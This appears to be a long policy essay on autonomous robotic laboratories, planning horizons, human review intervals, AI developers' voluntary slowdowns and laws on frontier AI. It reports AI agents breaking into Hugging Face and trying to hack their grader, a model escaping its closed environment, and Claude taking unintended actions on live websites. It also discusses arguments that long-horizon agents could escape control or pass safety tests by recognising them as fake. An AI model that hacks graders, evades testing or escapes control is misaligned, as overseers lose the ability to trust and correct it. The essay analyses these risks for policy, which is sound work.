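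The structural data predate AI's ability to predict most protein shapes, and they come from a field where a second answer adds little to the first. In fields with open-ended questions, two laboratories rarely do the same project, and a few weeks' delay should matter less. Competition can now also come from outside universities. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall mentions accusations that AI companies have scooped academic mathematicians.

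### What automated laboratories sell

Ginkgo Bioworks, a US biotechnology company, builds laboratories in which carts with robotic equipment pass samples to one another. It sells access to its own laboratory and builds others for customers. Its Cloud Lab, which opened in March 2026, lets researchers anywhere submit experiments, with prices starting at $39 a run, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. In September 2026 the pharmaceutical company Novo chose Ginkgo to build an autonomous laboratory at its new site in Waltham, Massachusetts. Chowdhry's *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site* lists speed, scale and reproducibility as the selling points.

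Ginkgo Bioworks's best-known demonstration used GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to improve a recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins outside living cells. The model designed a batch of reactions, robots mixed and measured them, and the model interpreted the data and formed new hypotheses for the next batch. R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 experiments over six months with minimal human intervention. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the resulting recipe made protein at 40% lower cost than the previous best and yielded 27% more per litre. Ginkgo now sells the reaction mix.

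A rule that a person must approve every reaction would have ruined this project, because someone would have had to make a decision every seven minutes for six months. But Blotnick reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks' Autonomous Laboratory Driven by OpenAI's GPT-5 Achieves 40% Improvement* that the reactions came in only six rounds, so approving each round would have taken six decisions. That would have been little work for the company, but the review would have been thin, since nobody reads 6,000 recipes closely. Software can catch obvious mistakes, such as the negative amount of water that GPT-5 specified in one case. Ginkgo's technicians noticed that mistake and ran the experiments anyway, in a slightly larger volume.

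The loss from a pause also depends on who owns the robots. While one Cloud Lab customer thinks over a plan, the robots can run another customer's experiments, so the first customer is delayed but Ginkgo loses little. A company that has bought its own laboratory has to find other work for the robots or leave them idle, though a company like Novo probably has other projects waiting.

Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, has larger ambitions. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research* describes a hundred AI scientists working on different hypotheses at once and sharing raw data every day, including data from failures, whereas human laboratories share findings every year or two. A monthly review interval would defeat the purpose of this arrangement. The arrangement would also be harder to review than the GPT-5 project, because a plan could be spread over many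 systems, none of which looks far ahead by itself.

People still make many of the decisions. NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* reports that scientists at Ginkgo ordinarily write the experimental designs and use AI to translate them into instructions for the robots. In the project with GPT-5, the model wrote the designs instead.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, run jointly by a university and a national laboratory, works on new materials overnight with nobody in the room. It runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the lab stops when a rack jams or a sample spills, and a graduate student then gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed. An AI agent proposes the next round of experiments, while people set the direction of the research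 and decide what to test.

The alarm at the A-Lab in Berkeley goes off when a machine breaks, but it wouldn't go off for a doubtful plan or conclusion. In 2023 the lab's researchers reported that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. They later had to correct the paper after outsiders questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Checking the results sooner would have taken some time, but the dispute took time too.

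### Whether choosing experiments is the slow part

Lookahead helps a system choose experiments, so it speeds up discovery only to the extent that choosing experiments is the bottleneck. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%. The scientists came from online panels, as Hall points out, so the sample may overrepresent frequent users of AI.

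Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists used Claude mainly for data analysis and writing. They used it much less for generating ideas and collecting data, the tasks that the 528 researchers in an accompanying survey considered most important, and hardly at all for most physical tasks.

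If testing is the slow step, a review interval costs very little, because the review is short compared with the experiment. Suppose that a person needs an hour to approve each round, and that someone is always available:

| System | Length of one round | Effect of an hour's review per round |
|---|---|---|
| Dye-mixing robot | 4.5 minutes | Takes 14 times as long |
| Catalyst robot | 17 minutes | Takes 4.5 times as long |
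| Ginkgo's laboratory with GPT-5 | About a month | Takes 0.1% longer |

If results arrive on Friday evening and nobody looks at them until Monday morning, the last figure rises to about 9%. Reviewing results in larger batches would help the two faster robots, but they would learn less from each result before choosing the next experiment.

Scientists already spend time checking AI output. Of those who save time with AI, 89% told Codreanu and colleagues that they spend more than a tenth of the saved time on verification, and 46% spend more than a quarter. At an average saving of seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. But scientists choose what to check. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about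 a third of requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise. A rule that required approval of everything would add work mainly on output that scientists now see no need to check.

A cap on lookahead matters more when many hypotheses are waiting to be tested, because each place in the laboratory is more valuable and a bad choice wastes more. In an earlier example, a greedy laboratory needed 130 experiments to find what a planning laboratory found in 100. The extra 30 would cost $1,170 at Ginkgo's lowest price. At $120,000 each, the estimate Hill and Stein use for redoing a typical protein structure, they would cost $3.6 million and take the place of 30 other experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* says that the cost of chemicals becomes the limiting factor in automated laboratories once robots can run thousands of reactions in the time people need for dozens.

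When testing capacity is short, review intervals slow a laboratory less and a cap on lookahead slows it more. A laboratory with slow, costly experiments might accept having a person approve each one beforehand and still want a system that plans several steps ahead. That combination gives up little speed. Its safety depends on whether the person can understand the plan.

Laboratories may not take much advantage of lookahead, though. Codreanu, interviewed by Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, says that a growing backlog forces researchers to decide which experiments to run first, and suggests that AI could score hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value. If the AI scores each hypothesis by itself, this is greedy selection. In the two-coin example, it would rank "look at coin $a$" last, since the result has no value without the other coin. About half of the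 surveyed scientists also said that AI encourages safer projects in their own work. A laboratory can therefore end up with a short horizon because it makes the queue easy to manage, and it wouldn't regard a formal limit as a loss.

Some selection also happens before a laboratory sees any proposal. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that when reasoning becomes abundant, selection starts while AI systems are still generating hypotheses. At that stage, a system could compare many sequences of experiments and submit only the first experiment of the best one. A cap on how far ahead the laboratory's own selection rule plans would not limit that comparison.

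### Where there is no slow experiment

Fields that can test ideas on a computer are not slowed in this way. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how far they can remove the validation bottleneck. Mathematics is ahead because software can check formal proofs. Biology is behind. Hall quotes the biomedical data scientist James Zou as saying that automation so far mostly covers some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

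Anthropic's economic scenarios give an idea of the stakes. Research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with the abilities AI has now, and rises by up to 15 or 16 times if AI takes over every stage that isn't physical. The report presents these figures as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as forecasts. A simple calculation shows what human review would do to the higher one. Suppose review takes 5% of the time that a project needs today, and the work must wait for it. The project then needs 1/16 of the original time for the automated work plus 1/20 for the review:

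$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{16} + \frac{1}{20}} \approx 9$$

With the review, output rises by a factor of 9 instead of 16. With current abilities, the same review would reduce a doubling to a factor of about 1.8. The faster the rest of the work becomes, the more a laboratory gains by dropping the review. The pressure to drop it should therefore be strongest in computational research, including research on AI itself, and will spread to other fields as robots take over more experiments.

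### What funders pay for

Public money is already going into laboratory robots. The US Department of Energy is funding a 97-robot laboratory at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State. Ginkgo will build it, and it should be running by 2030. A supercomputer centre at the national laboratory behind the A-Lab is also building a machine called Doudna, partly to link AI tools, instruments and data across the department. The National Science Foundation, another large US funder, made AI a research priority in a September 2026 statement and promised that AI would "transform" how scientists work.

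Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders. One answer is to use more robots to run experiments. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that, in the short term, experts could instead prune and reorder AI systems' requests for experiments. This human review would be meant to save laboratory time, with safety as a side benefit. But once a funder has paid for enough robots to clear the queue, the review becomes the slow step and laboratories have a reason to drop it.

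A funder has less to lose from a horizon limit than the laboratories it supports. If both laboratories in the catalyst race depend on the same funder, it doesn't matter to the funder which of them wins. A limit that applies to both delays the result by five months, but the funder doesn't lose priority. If a rival country is also in the race, the funder can lose priority too.

Rushed research also costs funders money. Improving a poor protein structure usually takes a new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on improving structures that competition had made worse. This work eventually restored most of the lost quality, but doing it carefully the first time would have cost less. The scientists who rushed kept the credit, and the extra cost came out of later research budgets.

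Funders may be able to reduce the pressure to rush by changing how they measure success. The government set no rule about pace for the structural-genomics groups but paid them for covering many kinds of protein, and they rushed the important ones less than other scientists did. The funding may not explain the whole difference, because scientists who take such jobs may care less about priority to begin with. Some journals have tried accepting scooped papers for a grace period, which gives the runner-up more of the credit. If funders did the same when judging grant applications, a laboratory that kept a horizon limit would lose less by finishing second.

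Philanthropic money can also pay for work that doesn't have to compete on speed. LawZero, which is developing the Scientist AI, doesn't need to sell a faster laboratory than Ginkgo's, so it can build a slower system. But a laboratory that adopted the system would still have to compete with other laboratories.

Limits on planning horizons are easiest to mandate before anyone depends on the speed they would remove. US funders have attached safety conditions to grants before, for research on recombinant DNA. The robots at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory aren't due until 2030, so the Department of Energy still has time to require that a person approve the next round of experiments at set points, and to have Ginkgo design the work around those approvals.

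## What AI developers did when safety cost them speed

The Department of Energy can write approval points into a contract before its robots arrive, but the companies that develop large language models have mostly decided for themselves how much speed to give up for safety. In 2026, several of them made such decisions in public. These decisions are the nearest evidence of how the companies would treat a horizon limit, though none of them concerned one. The companies matter because they set the outcome span of the models that laboratories use.

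The known cases probably make developers look more cautious than they are, because companies usually announce what they give up for safety and keep quiet about the precautions they skip. Outsiders rarely learn of the latter decisions, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

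### Restrictions on models, data and access

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its new model Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because it was far better than earlier models at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software first, and gave up revenue from other customers. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic therefore held back general sales for about two months, until it had a precaution that cost it less revenue. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic could probably wait that long without losing its lead.

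The Chinese company Moonshot accepted a lasting loss of capability when it left material about cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot still got about five-sixths of the possible improvement. Few paying customers need a model that is good at hacking, and those who compare the new model with the old one will still see a large advance. A short outcome span would be harder to sell, because planning ahead is useful to almost every customer.

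In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The suspension did not directly affect customers, and the company can still train and sell its models. However, tests without live internet are less realistic, so Anthropic may learn less about how its models behave. It is too early to tell how long the suspension will last.

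### Pauses after a break-in

OpenAI gave up more speed after a more serious failure. In the summer of 2026, a group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training.

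Other reports put the slowdown later. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes an August pause in which OpenAI moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes a September delay in training OpenAI's most powerful models. These may be stages of one pause or separate pauses.

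At least one of the delays was short. OpenAI said in August that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The model was on sale by 11 September. It was so popular that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A pause in training frees processors that a company can use to serve customers, so the slowdown may have been less of a sacrifice for OpenAI than it seems.

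The break-in gave OpenAI's managers a concrete reason to stop. A laboratory that adopts a horizon limit, however, has to give up speed before anything has gone wrong, and if the limit works, no incident will remind its managers why they adopted it.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Many developers have also said in advance when they would slow down, in safety frameworks that name the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it would then need. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), and most such measures are still voluntary.

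In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It allowed for loosening this commitment only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if any competitor passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. In the third version, from February 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did, and it separated the measures it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole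 industry.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

These clauses have a reasonable basis, since one careful company can't undo the harm by holding back if a reckless competitor has already released a dangerous system. But every company can make the same argument, and Anthropic's 2024 wording also covered a rival that was only on track to pass the threshold. If two companies each suspected the other was about to pass it, both could lower their safeguards even though neither had intended to go first. The players in the race experiment behaved somewhat like this, choosing Unsafe more often after their rival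 had, but they could see what their rival had done.

A laboratory could add the same kind of exception to a horizon limit by promising to keep its optimiser greedy unless a competitor switches to lookahead. But it would have to guess at the competitor's settings, and it might mistake a lucky run for lookahead and drop its limit. OpenAI's requirement to announce an adjustment would help, because the laboratory would have to state its suspicion publicly, and the competitor could then deny it and show its settings.

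### The call to pace the frontier

In 2026 some developers began to ask for a slowdown that would apply to all of them. In June Anthropic argued that the world should have a way to slow or temporarily halt AI development if necessary. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that Fortune (2026) describes as a request for the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one is needed. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

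Amodei's essay of 12 September was more urgent. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
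2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which reduce its privacy somewhat but don't require it to slow down. They could make a later agreement on speed possible, because rivals who can check on each other have less reason to fear that the others will secretly break it. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. He also says some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and need government support. Competition law is presumably the obstacle, since it generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

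Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right", though Berkowitz points out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. In the newsletter post *AI* (2026), Parekh writes that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. Huamani reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) that some technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

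These executives gave up little by agreeing in public, and their companies could benefit from a slowdown. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman expected the shift towards safety to have a downside but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American AI companies. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for a concentration of power in Anthropic's hands. A common speed limit does tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, so the leader has the most to gain from it, and Amodei says that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. These incentives don't make the proposal bad. The two laboratories looking for a catalyst could also both gain from a rule that neither would adopt alone.

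### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leading companies did sign something together. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the signatures of President Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei, Musk and Huang. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls and audits:

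1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training and after release. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the internal teams and receives the auditors' reports.

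None of these layers restricts how fast a company may develop AI or how long a model may work without approval. The accord creates no new legal requirements and mentions only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters that it was "a start". Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the companies' existing practices already matched the accord. Signing it therefore changed little for them.

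Outside evaluators have made the most visible progress since the accord. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR access like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto publication. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. They can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Both companies had promised this before the accord, so the accord may not have contributed much.

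The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards. Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was still proposing a starting point for such standards, along with limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. That suggests slow progress on anything that would bind all six companies.

For horizon limits, the accord's auditors could matter more than its controls. An evaluator with an employee's access can ask how a developer rewarded a model during training, which rivals and customers can't learn from the finished product. However, evaluators have this access at only a few large companies, and a university laboratory that sets up its own optimiser has no evaluators on site.

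### Anthropic slows down by itself

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. No common rule required the delay, and Anthropic said no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted the time to strengthen security and improve alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

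Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better software for detecting misuse. Parekh adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that over 100 others, including several of the most senior, were moving.

This probably sets a developer back more than the other voluntary measures do. Amodei notes that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up almost half its lead. Amodei also estimates that US companies lead China by at most six to twelve months, and the same delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that.

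Investors seem not to have minded the delay. The shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, but on the day of the announcement they rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reports the rise. One morning's share price depends on many things, and the company had been public for only eleven days. Still, the shares would probably not have risen like that if investors had considered the delay ruinous.

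Anthropic may recover some of what it gives up for safety by attracting staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. If careful companies attract better staff, restraint can be partly a commercial investment. A horizon limit could bring the same benefit only if staff and customers know and care about it. It is less visible than a six-week delay, which newspapers report, because few people will hear that an optimiser looks only one experiment ahead.

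For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. It can use the model immediately for safety and security research. This waiting period is the measure closest to a limit on an autonomous science system. It delays the use of AI in a field where experiments run on computers and human review slows work the most, but it doesn't restrict how far ahead the model plans.

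The cost of the wait can be estimated, because researchers still have the previous model. If research with the new model is $g$ times as fast, a wait of $w$ days sets them back by

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right)$$

days of work at the new speed. If $g$ = 1.5, for example, Anthropic loses a little under five days for each new frontier model. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers, which would cost 20 to 30 days on the same assumption. The cost also rises with the quality of the new model. At $g$ = 3, the 14-day wait costs more than nine days, so the company will be most tempted to cut it short when the new model is a large advance, which is also when caution is most valuable.

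### Small costs or shared costs

The cases fit two explanations. Developers may accept slowdowns that are small, temporary or a response to something that has just gone wrong. Or they may accept larger slowdowns if their rivals do the same.

| Measure | Reason for it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | New hacking ability | About two months before a similar model went on general sale |
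| OpenAI slows Astra | Cybersecurity concerns | Less than six weeks before launch |
| Moonshot removes training data | Risk of misuse | Built into the model |
| Anthropic suspends internet access in evaluations | Unintended actions on real websites | Since October 2026 |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | General concern about safety | At least until January 2027 |
| Anthropic waits before using new models in capability research | Fear of AI that improves itself too fast | 14 days per model, as an experiment |

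Most of these measures were small or brief. Anthropic's delay in November was more significant because it used up a good part of a narrow lead and no single incident had forced it. But the company was under pressure after months of incidents across the industry, an employee's very public resignation, and a surge of public and congressional anger. The delay is also temporary, and Anthropic describes its voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

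The evidence that developers would do more for safety together than alone comes mainly from their own writing. The clauses in their frameworks make safeguards depend on what rivals do. A more specific example is that Amodei wants a law to impose a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted alone. This fits Gan's model, in which laboratories accept more delay under a common rule. However, a proposed wait does not slow a company down unless it becomes law.

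When six companies did act together, they signed an accord with no speed limit. That counts against the idea that agreement among rivals is enough to produce real sacrifices, but it isn't a fair test, because the White House was openly hostile to new safety rules and the signatories had no way to enforce a stricter deal. Developers also seem more likely to match a rival's safety measure when it requires little sacrifice. OpenAI followed Anthropic on evaluators within a day, but no rival appears to have copied the 14-day wait. There is therefore stronger evidence that developers will accept small, temporary sacrifices than large ones, and nobody has yet tried a large sacrifice shared by all the leading developers.

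A cap on the number of experiments an optimiser looks ahead could seem a minor drawback wherever greedy selection already works well. A short outcome span for a general-purpose model would affect nearly everything the developer sells for as long as the limit lasted, and even MONA advises against using its method on current systems. A developer might accept it as a temporary measure until monitoring improves, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but the market is moving the other way. On the day its president signed the White House accord, OpenAI presented a range of products that make AI more persistent and independent.

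## Laws and proposals that would make a limit compulsory

A law could impose a short outcome span on every AI developer at once, so none would lose customers to a rival by going first. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) came closest to proposing this in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. They argued that governments should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Bengio, who later proposed the Scientist AI, co-wrote the article.

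### A ban on long-term planning agents

The Center for AI Policy Podcast's 2024 interview with Michael Cohen gave the article's definition of a long-term planning agent, which is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The definition does not specify how long that horizon must be. The ban would apply only to agents capable enough to escape human control.

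An optimiser that looks ten experiments ahead might meet the definition if each experiment took a month. But the ban wouldn't cover an optimiser that can only propose dye mixtures, because it won't escape anyone's control. A general-purpose model trained on year-long research projects could be illegal. The ban would therefore affect laboratories mainly by limiting which models they could buy.

The argument for the ban starts with an advanced agent whose goal is to maximise its reward. If people can withhold that reward, the agent gains by taking them out of the process. Cohen and colleagues think that long-term planners with other goals have a similar incentive. In the interview, Cohen added some conditions. The agent must understand the world at least as well as people do and be open to the possibility that tampering with its own reward signal pays off. The downside of trying this must not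 be too large, and a takeover must be possible.

A safety test, which regulators would normally ask for, is too dangerous to run if it offers the agent a real chance to escape, and a fake chance works only on agents that don't recognise it as fake. Suppose half of all candidate agents would escape if they could. Harmless agents always pass the fake test, and dangerous ones pass only if they recognise it. If dangerous agents recognise it 10% of the time, an agent that passes still has a 9% chance of being dangerous. If they recognise it 90% of the time, the chance is 47%, barely lower than the 50% before the test. Cohen warns that years of good results with weaker agents would be no evidence about agents that can recognise a test.

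The law would therefore need other signs of capability. Cohen suggests a list of abilities that would let an agent escape, and estimates of the computing power and training needed to produce them. Developers could still build systems that use less than some amount of computing power, and systems that purely imitate people. He admits that computing power is a crude measure.

A ban like this would also stop harmless systems. Cohen accepts that some long-term planners would be "not only benign but magnificent", but he says nobody knows how to build them reliably, and he doesn't expect researchers to find a sharp boundary soon. Science would lose a lot under such a ban, because many laboratories would like to buy a system that plans a year of experiments well.

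Others regard the danger as speculation, and Cohen complains that many academics dismiss the argument for that reason without finding a fault in it. Still, a legislature would have to give up real discoveries to avoid a danger that, if the proposal is right, nobody can safely demonstrate. The word "designed" also leaves a gap, since Hubinger and colleagues warned that a model may learn to pursue distant goals even if nobody intended it to.

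Cohen has proposed one kind of agent that would avoid the problem. It talks with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens, so it gains nothing from the effects its advice later has outside. In a laboratory, it could suggest an experiment, but its episode would have to end before a robot carried the experiment out. Cohen grants that this would be inconvenient for some applications. His interviewer, Jakub Kraus, expected businesses to build agents without such a constraint unless someone intervened.

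### Counting actions

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person steps in. Osogami argues that thresholds on training computation miss the computation agents do while running, which increasingly gives them their abilities. An agent can also store the results of one run for the next, or retrain itself so that a plan it once had to search for becomes a single step, which makes it hard to establish how much computation went into a decision.

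In the simplest version of the rule, an agent may take $T$ actions in a row once experience has shown that all sequences of $T-1$ actions carry very low risk. An agent would need 19 years to get from 10 actions to 1,000 if a regulator raised the limit by one action a week, and seven years if the regulator doubled it every year. Osogami writes that the scheme would inevitably, and intentionally, slow the growth of autonomy.

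The rule leaves open what counts as an action. Osogami suggests counting steps with tangible effects, such as commands to outside software or physical equipment, and ignoring internal reasoning. In a robotic laboratory, the unit makes an enormous difference. Suppose the law requires human approval after every 50 actions:

| System | What counts as one action | Actions in the whole run | Stops for approval |
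|---|---|---|---|
| Dye-mixing robot | A finished mixture | 48 | 0 |
| Dye-mixing robot | Adding a liquid or taking a measurement | Up to 240 | Up to 4 |
| Catalyst robot | An experiment | 688 | 13 |
| Ginkgo's laboratory with GPT-5 | A reaction | 36,000 | 719 |
| Ginkgo's laboratory with GPT-5 | A batch of reactions | 6 | 0 |

Under Osogami's scheme, developers or operators would file a list of permitted actions, a proposed limit with an explanation of how they count steps toward it, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. A regulator would then decide. A laboratory racing its competitors would propose the largest unit it could justify, so the regulator would need to set a standard unit. This could be one decision, counted each time the system receives new results and chooses what to do next. The count would be 48 for the dye robot and about six for Ginkgo's laboratory, but each decision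 at Ginkgo covers about 6,000 reactions and so can do more harm.

The rule does not restrict internal reasoning, so it limits how many experiments a system can run between reviews but not how far ahead it can plan. A system could plan 1,000 experiments ahead, carry out 50, get approval and continue. When several agents share a plan, Osogami would count their linked actions together. If a hundred AI scientists each ran 40 experiments and built on one another's results, the total would be 4,000, even though each agent stayed below 50. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up collaborating by chance.

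Osogami notes that an agent might behave well until a date it has chosen in advance. Such an agent would behave well in every short sequence and so be allowed a longer one, a weakness in the safety evidence that Cohen would recognise. The rule works better against accidents that build up gradually, because a slightly longer run gives some warning of what a much longer one would do.

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph propose measuring an AI system's agency directly, as a property separate from its intelligence, rather than counting actions.

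### What current laws require

Current laws mostly require AI developers to disclose information. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train. Their developers must publish a report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

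The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes two kinds of autonomous behavior. In one, a model commits a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the other, a model evades the control of its developer or user. Either counts if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law requires developers to manage these risks, but it still allows laboratory robots to run overnight with no one present.

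The law could nevertheless make a voluntary limit partly compulsory, because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer wrote a cap on outcome spans into its framework and later dropped it, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Its rivals would then find out quickly, which would remove most of the advantage of dropping the cap.

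The fine is a weaker deterrent. It exceeds the $880,000 that a laboratory could gain by defecting in a $10 million race, but in a $1 billion race the gain would be $88 million. Developers may also redact trade secrets, which would probably include the details of how a company rewards its models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with the same thresholds. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version exempts academic research and drops the third-party audits in earlier drafts.

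Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Large developers there will need an independent audit every year, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since leading developers operate in all of them.

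As Osogami explains, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, describes how developers of such models can meet their duties and includes loss of control among the risks they should assess. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Laboratory research is not on the list of high-risk uses, and the Act exempts systems that serve only scientific research.

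| Law | Safety framework | Incident reports | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published | Within 15 days | No compulsory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published | Within 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Published, from 2028 | Required | Annual audit, from 2028 |
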